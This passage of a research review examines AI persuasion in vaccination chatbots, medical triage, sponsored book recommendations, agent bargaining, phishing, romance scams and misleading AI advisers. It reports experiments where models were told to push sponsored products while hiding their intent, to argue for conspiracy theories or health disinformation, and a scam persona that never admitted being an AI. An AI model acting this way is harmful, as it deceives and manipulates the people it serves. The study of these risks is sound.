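Another explanation is that parents tend to have the same worries, so a leaflet can answer them in advance. When parents in China used a chatbot about the HPV vaccine, 89% asked about safety and side effects (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*). In Hong Kong, older people asked a chatbot 164 questions about the pneumococcal vaccine, and its prepared answers covered all but nine (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote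 Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*). People who believe in conspiracies, by contrast, often bring their own evidence, which a standard list of facts may not address.

This explanation seems more convincing because it also accounts for the different results of the conspiracy experiments. The evidence for it is still indirect, since neither HPV trial varied how common the parents' concerns were. Researchers could test it directly by recruiting parents with unusual objections and checking whether the chatbot persuades them more than the leaflet does.

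The chatbot and the leaflet may have tied because parents gave them equal attention. Both groups had to spend at least three minutes, and few people give a leaflet that long in a waiting room. Sehgal and colleagues cite an earlier American trial in which a chatbot beat a CDC brochure, but the parents there spent much longer with the chatbot. The gap between intending to vaccinate and doing it cannot explain the tie, because the researchers measured the chatbot and the leaflet on the same scale of intentions.

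### From intention to vaccination

None of the messages in the main HPV trial detectably raised vaccination itself. Parents who had talked with the usual-style chatbot had 1.7 times the odds of reporting a vaccinated child after 45 days, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.3, so the true effect could be a slight decrease or a tripling of the odds. About 9% of the children whose parents stayed in the study had been vaccinated by then. With roughly 220 parents per group, the smallest increase that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was about

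√(16 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 220) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

An increase of 5 points would matter a great deal to a health agency, and this trial would probably have missed it.

The trial in China included more parents and did find a difference. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned 180 school classes, with 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15, to two weeks with a vaccine chatbot or to usual care, which was the existing local promotion. Most families there pay for the vaccine themselves.

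| After two weeks | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Appointment booked | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Parent consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |

Parents with the chatbot were nearly four times as likely to vaccinate or book, yet their willingness was not significantly higher. This is almost the reverse of the result in the main trial. Most of these parents were already willing, but hardly any had acted. Within the two weeks, about 10% of willing parents with the chatbot vaccinated or booked, compared with fewer than 3% of those without it. The chatbot may therefore have helped mainly by telling parents who already wanted the vaccine what it cost, which type to choose and where to get it. A good leaflet might have done the same, but this trial did not include one. Most of the gain was in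 appointments, which some families may not have kept.

Wang and colleagues gave 374 Hong Kong residents aged 65 or over four monthly sessions with one of two chatbots, and checked receipts to confirm vaccinations. The standard chatbot sent everyone much the same video. The tailored one chose a video to suit how ready the person was to get vaccinated, answered questions from a prepared set and, for people who planned to get the vaccine soon, listed nearby hospitals and asked when and where they would go. Vaccination rates were 29.4% with the tailored chatbot and 18.7% with the standard one. The tailored chatbot followed rules and matched keywords, so the result doesn't show that a language model would do as well, but it suggests that practical help and repetition can get people to act. When an AI fundraiser beat professional canvassers, its largest lead over them was also in scores for helping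 people make concrete plans.

People can still be better than a chatbot at persuading others about treatment. According to the review *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, a chatbot that encouraged adolescent men who have sex with men to take HIV-prevention medicine led to fewer appointments and less use of the medicine than peer-led programmes did. Unlike the canvassers and debaters, peers have a relationship with the people they are persuading.

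### Chatbots asked for false health information

Someone could use the same abilities to put people off a vaccine. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* tested whether six consumer chatbots would produce health disinformation on request. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses.

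Claude's resistance may not extend to other subjects, since Claude Opus 4.6 usually argued for conspiracy theories when instructed to. Companies add moderation to their consumer apps, so the same model may behave differently outside those apps.

These results show what a model will write, but the test of the six chatbots did not measure whether the text would change a patient's mind. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* gives a reason for concern. Models often back false health claims with a causal explanation and scientific-sounding language, which make misinformation more plausible and easier to remember. Applying this to patients is an inference from more general evidence.

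The conspiracy experiments make it plausible that a false case against a vaccine could work, at least within one session, but the size of the effect is harder to guess. Parents may be more careful about their own child than about whether the moon landing was faked, and those in the HPV trial started at 27 out of 100, so they had little room to fall. A chatbot arguing against vaccination could have the largest effect on people who already intend to vaccinate, and the HPV trials mostly left them out. Testing this on real parents would be hard to justify unless the researchers corrected the false claims straight afterwards.

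### Asking a chatbot what to do

Most people who use a chatbot about their health ask it a question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that medical knowledge, at least in 2024-era models, was not enough to help them. Doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults up to two scenarios each and asked them to choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

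The chatbot users and the control group each chose the right level of care only about 43% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming at least one relevant condition. About a third of the chatbot users did so, which implies that about 47% of the control group did.

The models did much better without people. Given a whole scenario, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average. In conversation, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the information. Fewer than 35% of users put a relevant condition in their final answer, so about half of the models' correct suggestions were missing from those answers.

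Users seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. In 100 conversations, the models would have suggested about 221 conditions, 34% of them right. The users would then have listed 133, about 51 of them right. Picking 133 at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 45 correct ones. A few people steered a model away from a mistake, and one withheld details to test it, but most apparently had no good way to check the suggestions.

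The participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone with real chest pain would probably describe it more fully. Newer models may also ask better questions, which would help fill in missing information. It is less clear that they would help people choose between suggestions, unless fewer of the suggestions were wrong. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, found in interviews that people use these tools to gather and analyse information but make the final decision themselves. A better model improves care only if the person can use its answer.

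A model that is more accurate than its users may still not help them much. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that language models chose the right level of care 58% to 76% of the time, compared with 47% to 62% for laypeople, so even a user who followed the model exactly would often choose the wrong level of care.

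### The doctor who comes next

Many patients who talk to a chatbot go on to see a doctor, whereas a voter who talks to one may never hear a reply from the other side. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these doctor visits at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, they began offering a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with 117 of the hospital's doctors. The comparison between the two groups covers 11,666 visits.

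Nobody had told the chatbot to persuade, but its advice favored diagnostic tests over antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without a warning 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%.

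Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it. If the offer changed nothing for the rest, the effect on users was about six times as large, or

4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points fewer prescriptions.

The effect is surprisingly large for conversations that averaged little more than one question and one answer. The smaller figure, which covers everyone offered the chatbot, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on who chose to use it.

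The changes occurred mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views, and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. Doctors can evidently reject a chatbot's advice, but many accept some of it. Patients with access also said they were less satisfied and less likely to follow the doctor's advice, although only 13% of patients answered that survey.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of legal liability. That is plausible, but a careful pharmacist would also warn about antibiotics. It is also unclear whether patients benefited. Chinese hospitals overprescribe, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been needed. In China's HPV trial, the chatbot sent many more parents to a professional, who could correct its mistakes. The hospital experiment shows that a patient's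 chatbot can also change what the doctor does.

Where medical evidence clearly favours one side, a chatbot can be both persuasive and accurate. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, an automated check rated 0.4% of 15,559 claims medically inaccurate, a far lower share than for the most persuasive political chatbots. Chatbots' general knowledge of vaccination is less reliable. Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, put 90 multiple-choice questions to four chatbots, and the share of correct answers ranged from 86% for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini. A health agency can check a vaccine chatbot against official guidance, and correcting its errors would probably not make it much less persuasive.

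Official guidance helps less with a question such as whether a headache is an emergency, because the answer depends on details the patient may not mention. In Bean and colleagues' study, two participants sent a model very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the second answer could have died, but one such answer barely changes an average over 1,298 participants.

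## Sales assistants, bargaining agents and fraud

A health agency's chatbot usually promotes something that is good for the patient, but a shop earns more from some choices than from others, and the customer may not know which. Companies already sell this kind of influence. Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the test reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

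*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured how much a chatbot can influence what people buy. In January and February 2026, each of 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks chose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles averaging $7.40. Software randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and people choosing freely would pick one about 20% of the time.

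Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top of each results page. The rest talked to a chatbot that showed its recommendations in a row and ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. In the simplest version, the sponsored book came first in the row, but the model described every book neutrally. In the other versions, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. In one of these, they also added a "Sponsored" label and warned people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books. In another, they told the model to hide what it was doing.

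| How the books were sold | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. It is averaged over everyone, and people who noticed nothing count as zero.

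Putting sponsored books first on the search page had little effect, and replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. The large increase came only when the model had instructions to persuade.

Some of the 61.2% would have picked a sponsored book anyway. Suppose a share s of the participants took the sponsored book because of the chatbot and everyone else chose as if at random. Then

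s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.612,

which gives s = 0.515. By this rough estimate, the persuasive chatbot decided the choice for about half of the people who used it. The same calculation gives 44% with the label and 26% when the model hid its intent. These effects are far larger than the few percentage points of vote share that chatbots gained for candidates, presumably because hardly anyone has a firm loyalty to one unfamiliar book over another.

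The five models did not differ significantly. But only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 points.

### What the label changed

The label and warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such labels may not be enough to protect customers. That seems right, since more than half of those who saw the label still chose a sponsored book. But the label may have had some effect, because the published standard errors imply an interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also between two experiments that recruited participants separately, one in January and one in February, so random assignment does not fully rule out other differences between the groups.

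A small reduction would fit the other evidence. The warning about the AI's purpose in *Just the Facts* reduced the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs by about 17%, and the label reduced the effect above chance by about 14%. Neither experiment was precise enough to distinguish so small a reduction from none. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which had about 1,500 participants discuss policies with a chatbot, found that disclosing an intent to persuade reduced persuasion. Its results also suggest that a label that only identifies the partner as an AI would do little, because 98% of participants who saw no such label knew they had talked to a chatbot.

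In the book experiment, the label roughly doubled the detection score, but the score was still surprisingly low for people who had been warned and could see the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that a chatbot open about its sponsors wasn't biased. The label did not change the models' behaviour, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

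The version that hid its intent to persuade convinced 14.8 percentage points fewer people than the labelled version, a significant difference within a single experiment. A shop choosing between the two would therefore sell more sponsored books with the labelled version. Salvi and colleagues describe concealed persuasion as the most worrying combination, because it still had a large effect while few people detected it. But the shop's best option in this experiment was to persuade openly without a label, so it would probably add one only if the law required it.

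### Selling one book by neglecting the others

The models promoted sponsored books mostly by writing more about them, an average of 67 extra words, and praising them more warmly. They rarely invented facts about them. They also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book.

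That association doesn't prove that disparaging the alternatives persuaded people. The models chose their tactics in response to each person, and they might have used different ones with people who were easier to persuade. They also praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, so the experiment had almost no conversations without praise for comparison. Still, the pattern resembles paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

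Customers may be able to counter this by asking for a table. Earlier research found that most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when an operator gently nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a request about thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. This makes sense if the models persuade partly by neglecting other options, because a table gives every option the same columns and about the same space. The test measured what models recommended, not what people bought, and the request only helps customers who know to make it. It would probably work better for flights, which people can compare on price and time, than for novels.

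### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or trade it for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% in each condition kept the book, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot created real conviction, since people who had only been talked into a choice should have given it up readily.

The inference is reasonable but fairly weak. Roughly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book worth several times as much, so most cared little about their choice, however they had made it. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so people steered towards one lost nothing on average. A real advertiser might promote a worse or more expensive book, and customers might regret that choice more.

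The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search page. If about 35% had kept their book at first, a fall of 5 points means one in seven of them changed their minds. The group that saw the label and warning changed as much as the other persuasion groups, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the label.

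### When both sides send an agent

Customers could also send their own AI agent to deal with the shop's. The risk is that the shop's agent is better at bargaining.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost. They exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds. To estimate the cost of a weak agent, the researchers compared 39 sales that every pairing had completed with sales in which DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

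| Weaker agent facing DeepSeek-R1 | When it buys | When it sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Pays 2.1% more | Receives 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pays about 2% more | Receives 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Pays 1.1% more | Receives 6.9% less |

These percentages compare average payments in dollars. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so expensive property must dominate them. The average discount from the retail price is less sensitive to expensive property, and it shows the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1% off when it bought from a copy of itself, and GPT-3.5 got 3.0%.

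A seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price. Suppose a shop bought something for $80 and would have sold it for $94, making $14. If its agent accepts 14.1% less, the price is about $80.75 and the profit is about 75 cents.

Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with their opponents' skill. Qwen2.5-7B accepted deals above its budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Some agents told the seller their budget and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. One such mistake could cost a user more than paying slightly too much on many purchases.

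### Anthropic's employee market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings, whereas nobody in that simulation owned anything or could complain about a deal. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each had $100 to spend. Claude agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for them without checking back.

Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus runs produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees exchanged goods according to that run, so nobody lost real money because of the weaker model.

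People represented by Haiku agents got measurably worse deals than those represented by Opus agents. For the same item, an Opus agent received $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These gaps are fairly large, since the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. In the most striking example, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

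The price effects are statistically significant (p = 0.030 for selling and 0.015 for buying), but their size is uncertain. Software assigned the agents at random but did not choose which deals went ahead. Anthropic notes that the figures may overstate Opus's price advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

Users hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight of the participating employees had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and ranked what they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen ranked the Opus run higher, and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher.

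With 28 people, at least 20 had to prefer the same model for the result to be significant, so the study may have missed a slight preference for Opus. But users were unusually well placed to notice a difference between the models, because they saw the results of all four runs before answering. Someone selling a bike in an ordinary market would see only the $38.

### The cost of a small gap

Suppose two Haiku agents would agree on $20 for an item. Adding Anthropic's two estimates gives these prices:

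| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has Haiku | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| Seller has Opus | $22.68 | $20.23 |

If everyone else uses Opus, someone with a Haiku agent sells the item for $17.55 instead of $20.23 and buys a similar one for $22.68 instead of $20.23. Losing $2.68 on a sale is easy to miss. But a person who sells one such item and buys another every week loses

52 × ($2.68 + $2.45) ≈ $267 a year,

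on trades worth about $2,100. The loss is nearly 13% of the total.

Whether a better agent is worth paying for depends on how often someone trades and how large the deals are. If it cost $20 a month more, a hypothetical price, it would have to save $240 a year, which takes 94 deals at an average gain of about $2.57 each. One expensive purchase could be enough, since the 2% that a weak buyer overpaid in the simulation would be $600 on a $30,000 car.

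The table also shows that these gains largely cancel out when both sides upgrade. If both move from Haiku to Opus, the price only goes from $20.00 to $20.23, and both pay for the better model. But if just one side went back to Haiku, it would lose about $2.50 a deal. The company selling the models could get most of the benefit, unless better agents also find worthwhile deals that weaker ones would have missed.

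*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposals for protecting people with weaker agents. One is to give everyone a decent basic agent, and the other is to match agents only with others of similar ability. Matching would remove nearly all of the price gap in the table, but it would stop people with weak agents from trading with everyone else, which could cost them more than a few dollars. It is unclear whether inequality between agents would be worse than today's inequality, since richer people can already hire better lawyers and brokers.

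### When the stronger model does not get the better deal

A single rating for each model predicted the results of the debate tournament well, but it would predict bargaining results less well. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. The researchers measured how much the two sides gained in total and how they divided it.

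Stronger models created larger total gains. In the pairing Liang and Xu describe, the stronger model also got a larger share against a weaker model from the same company. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, the buyer got 37.9% of the gains if it was also GPT-5.2 and 35.2% if it was GPT-5-mini.

Between companies, capability poorly predicted which model got more. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' strongest models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Someone choosing an agent might therefore want one company's model for buying and another's for selling.

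This qualifies Project Deal, which compared only two models from one company. The two studies also seem to disagree about instructions. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, while Liang and Xu found that the level of patience set in an agent's instructions had the strongest influence on how the gains were divided. This is possibly because both sides in Liang and Xu's experiment knew the stated patience, which changed what each could expect from holding out, whereas an instruction to "negotiate hard" may change only the agent's tone.

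The weakest models in Liang and Xu's study agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for middling models and none for the strongest. Such contracts are probably a bigger danger than getting a slightly smaller share, but they are easier to prevent because software can calculate the profit on a contract and block any deal that would lose money.

### A better price does not mean a changed mind

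These results show only that one agent got better terms, not that it persuaded anyone. A price can move because an agent opens with a high figure, waits longer or finds another buyer. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents showed interest, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. There is no evidence that the buyer who paid $65 thought more highly of the stone than the buyer who paid $35.

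Liang and Xu's experiment gives stronger evidence for this distinction. In some negotiations, the agents could send only numerical offers, so there were no arguments to believe. The three companies still ranked in the same order, so words cannot account for the overall pattern. Words did have some influence, because removing them raised GPT-5-mini's average buyer share from 41.9% to 51.3%.

An agent that believes a seller's false claim has been persuaded, even if nobody bargains over the price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market where customers' agents ordered from restaurants and contractors. Some businesses claimed awards they had never won or quoted invented reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sign of being influenced, while GPT-4o and two small open models paid these businesses more often.

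The same agents also strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Every model chose it 60% to 100% of the time, so a restaurant gained more from replying quickly than from being good. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that was hardest to deceive, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

More choice could make the results worse. When agents got 100 search results instead of three, the value customers received, minus the price they paid, fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o's customers and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4's. These customers were also simulated, so the study doesn't show whether real ones would notice. The models are from 2025 and newer ones may compare offers better, but the results show that reasoning well about claims is a different skill from shopping well.

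### Winning trust for fraud

Fraud usually requires the victim to believe something false, so it has more in common with the persuasion experiments than with bargaining. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can get strangers to give money to a real charity. Researchers cannot ethically test whether AI systems can steal people's money, so they measure smaller steps, such as whether someone clicks on a link.

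The best-known result concerns phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal information. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked links in personalised messages from an automated system. About as many people clicked links in messages from human experts, while 12% did so in traditional phishing messages.

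The models in that experiment are now old, and people who click on a link don't necessarily lose money. The comparison with human experts matters most, because it suggests that AI gave criminals no extra skill at writing a single message. AI could still increase fraud by making expert-quality messages cheaper to produce. A person can research and write only a limited number a day, while an automated system can send them to people who wouldn't have been worth an expert's time.

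### A week with a false friend

Romance scammers spend weeks or months becoming a victim's friend or partner, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with human operators at the trust-building stage. The system ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with help from GPT-4o, both now outdated.

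Twenty-two people each texted with two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One was a trained member of university staff and the other was an AI. The conversations were platonic, and the researchers monitored them for signs of distress. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

Participants trusted the AI more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007), and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. They also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one said talking to it was almost addictive. Of the 22 participants, 20 correctly guessed which partner was the AI, but the researchers had already told them that one of the two was.

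The percentages are based on small counts. Ten people installed the app the AI recommended, and four installed the one the human recommended. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but that depends on how many people installed both apps. In a simple test, p is about 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 0.18 if none of them did. The human also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may just have found more useful. Ten other people enrolled in the study but dropped out.

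The human partners were also a fairly weak comparison. They had six hours of training and did the work as part of their ordinary jobs, while real scammers have months of practice and are often forced to meet quotas. Gressel and colleagues point out that a real operator might do better. But a week is short for a romance scam, and most of the participants came from a university community and were probably more used to technology than many victims.

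The result on trust seems more reliable than the one on compliance. It differs from the findings on political persuasion because telling people facts explains little about why they came to like a partner over a week. The AI may have won mostly by being attentive. It replied readily, restarted conversations that had gone quiet and kept showing interest in whatever the person said. A human operator with other duties would struggle to do that for one person, let alone dozens.

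Criminals already use these models, though mostly to help human operators. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was part of their daily work, for tasks such as translation and polishing messages. Nobody described a fully automated scam. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% did the early, text-based work that an AI might take over, while senior staff handled the money. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than the models.

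Existing safeguards would do little to stop it. When researchers asked the models behind such a persona whether they were AIs, none disclosed that they were. Three content filters also failed to identify any of 250 artificial romance-scam conversations as scams. One flagged 18.8% of them, but because it misclassified harmless remarks as harassment. Nearly every message is friendly, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to flag. Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows the whole conversation and looks for warning signs such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money.

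## Learners advised by a model that may be wrong

A student who learns something false from an AI tutor may not find out for years, whereas fraud victims usually find out once their money is gone. Students mostly ask a tutor about things they don't know, so they can't easily check the answers. They are safer if they can notice when an adviser is unreliable or an explanation is flawed.

Jones and colleagues tested both abilities in four experiments. People first answered 30 puzzles with two possible answers each and rated their confidence from 0 (entirely unsure) to 100 (certain). In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and people had to choose the day when it is half its day 10 size. The tempting answer is day 5, but the right one is day 9. Students in the first two experiments got 49% of the puzzles right, no better than guessing.

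Each person then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each. In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. People were told only that the adviser might not always be correct. The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired.

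### Learning whom to trust

The table gives the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation. "Feedback" means the software showed students the right answer after each conversation.

| Last puzzle | Feedback | Adviser right until then | Half right | Wrong until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
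| One the student was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong four times, but it still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure of their answer, when about 40% would have switched by chance. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The always-wrong adviser did 10 points better than the always-right one in the last row, but those two groups had only 97 students in total. The true difference could be anywhere from about 10 points in favour of the always-right adviser to about 30 points in favour of the always-wrong one.

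The last two rows come from one experiment that randomly assigned which students got feedback, so they are the best evidence of its effect. Feedback lowered the bad adviser's success from 48% to 21% and raised the good adviser's from 38% to 67%. Jones and colleagues conclude from all four experiments that trust in AI advisers starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained. That fits the other experiments, but in this one, students who were sure of their answer seem to have gained trust as well.

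In this experiment the adviser was always wrong on the last puzzle, so trusting it could not help these students there. Two-thirds of those whose adviser had been perfect until then gave up a right answer that they had been about 95% confident in. This wasn't necessarily foolish, because they had just learned that the adviser was right four times out of four and that two of the answers they had felt surest about were wrong. Someone who follows such an adviser will usually gain but will occasionally be badly misled.

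The lack of any effect without feedback is partly due to the study's design. People can often judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them about things they know, but Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. Every student was confidently right about two of the first four puzzles and confidently wrong about the other two, and every adviser agreed with the student on two and disagreed on two. Students who didn't know which answers were right could therefore see no difference between a perfect adviser and a useless one except in the quality of their arguments. Agreement would be a more useful clue for learners who are right about most of what they feel sure of.

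In the second experiment, which had no feedback, students estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they followed all the advisers equally often. Even with feedback, most students in the first experiment took the always-wrong adviser's advice on the last puzzle, although they rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7 afterwards. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

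Another worrying result was that unsure students became more confident after the conversations without becoming more accurate. In the first experiment, their average confidence on the last puzzle rose from 21 to 76, while the share who were right went from 51% to 47%. Such a student has learned nothing about the puzzle but has little reason to look up the answer.

### Other people as advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants on Prolific. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start. When the adviser and the person disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

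The human advisers were ordinary people who often didn't understand the puzzles they were arguing about, so they were far weaker opponents than the debaters and canvassers Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. The AI also wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' messages in roughly the same time.

A good track record helped only the AI. In the last conversation, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers succeeded 51% and 45% of the time, a difference well within chance. A likely reason is that people gave obviously bad explanations even when they had the right answer, so learning that they had been right didn't inspire much trust. When they argued for the true side, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall), compared with about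 5% for GPT-5.

A more persuasive adviser isn't always better for the learner. On the last puzzle, the adviser always disagreed with the person and was right about half the time, so the expected share of right answers is one half plus half the truth advantage, as it is for the judge of a debate. The humans succeeded 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, which gives

1/2 + (0.65 − 0.33) / 2 = 66%.

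GPT-5 persuaded learners 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, so if it were right half the time, learners would answer correctly 57.5% of the time. By this calculation, learners did better with the human advisers, who were less persuasive, because they rejected more of the humans' bad advice. The difference between the two truth advantages is not statistically significant (p = .27), so the humans' lead may be due to chance. The lead would also disappear if the advisers were nearly always right, because learners who weren't persuaded would then mostly be rejecting correct answers.

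### What confidence does to the truth advantage

Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations from the four experiments. In each conversation, an AI disagreed with the person, and its track record didn't indicate whether it was right. They fitted a curve that uses the person's initial confidence and whether the AI's answer was true to predict how often the AI persuades the person.

| Person's initial confidence | AI succeeds with the true answer | AI succeeds with the false answer | Truth advantage |
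|---|---|---|---|
| 50 out of 100 | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90 out of 100 | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

A rating of 0 on this scale means entirely unsure, as if tossing a coin. Taken literally, a rating of 50 means believing there is a 75% chance of being right, and a rating of 90 means a 95% chance. So even people who leaned clearly towards their own answer gave it up about as readily for a false answer as for a true one.

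The truth advantage grows because people who are right are much harder to persuade when they are confident, while people who are wrong are only slightly harder to persuade, a difference that could be due to chance. Presumably many of those who are right know something that contradicts the AI's argument, while those who are wrong have only a strong feeling. Confidence alone was a poor guide to accuracy on these puzzles, since 45% of the answers that people rated 90 or higher were wrong.

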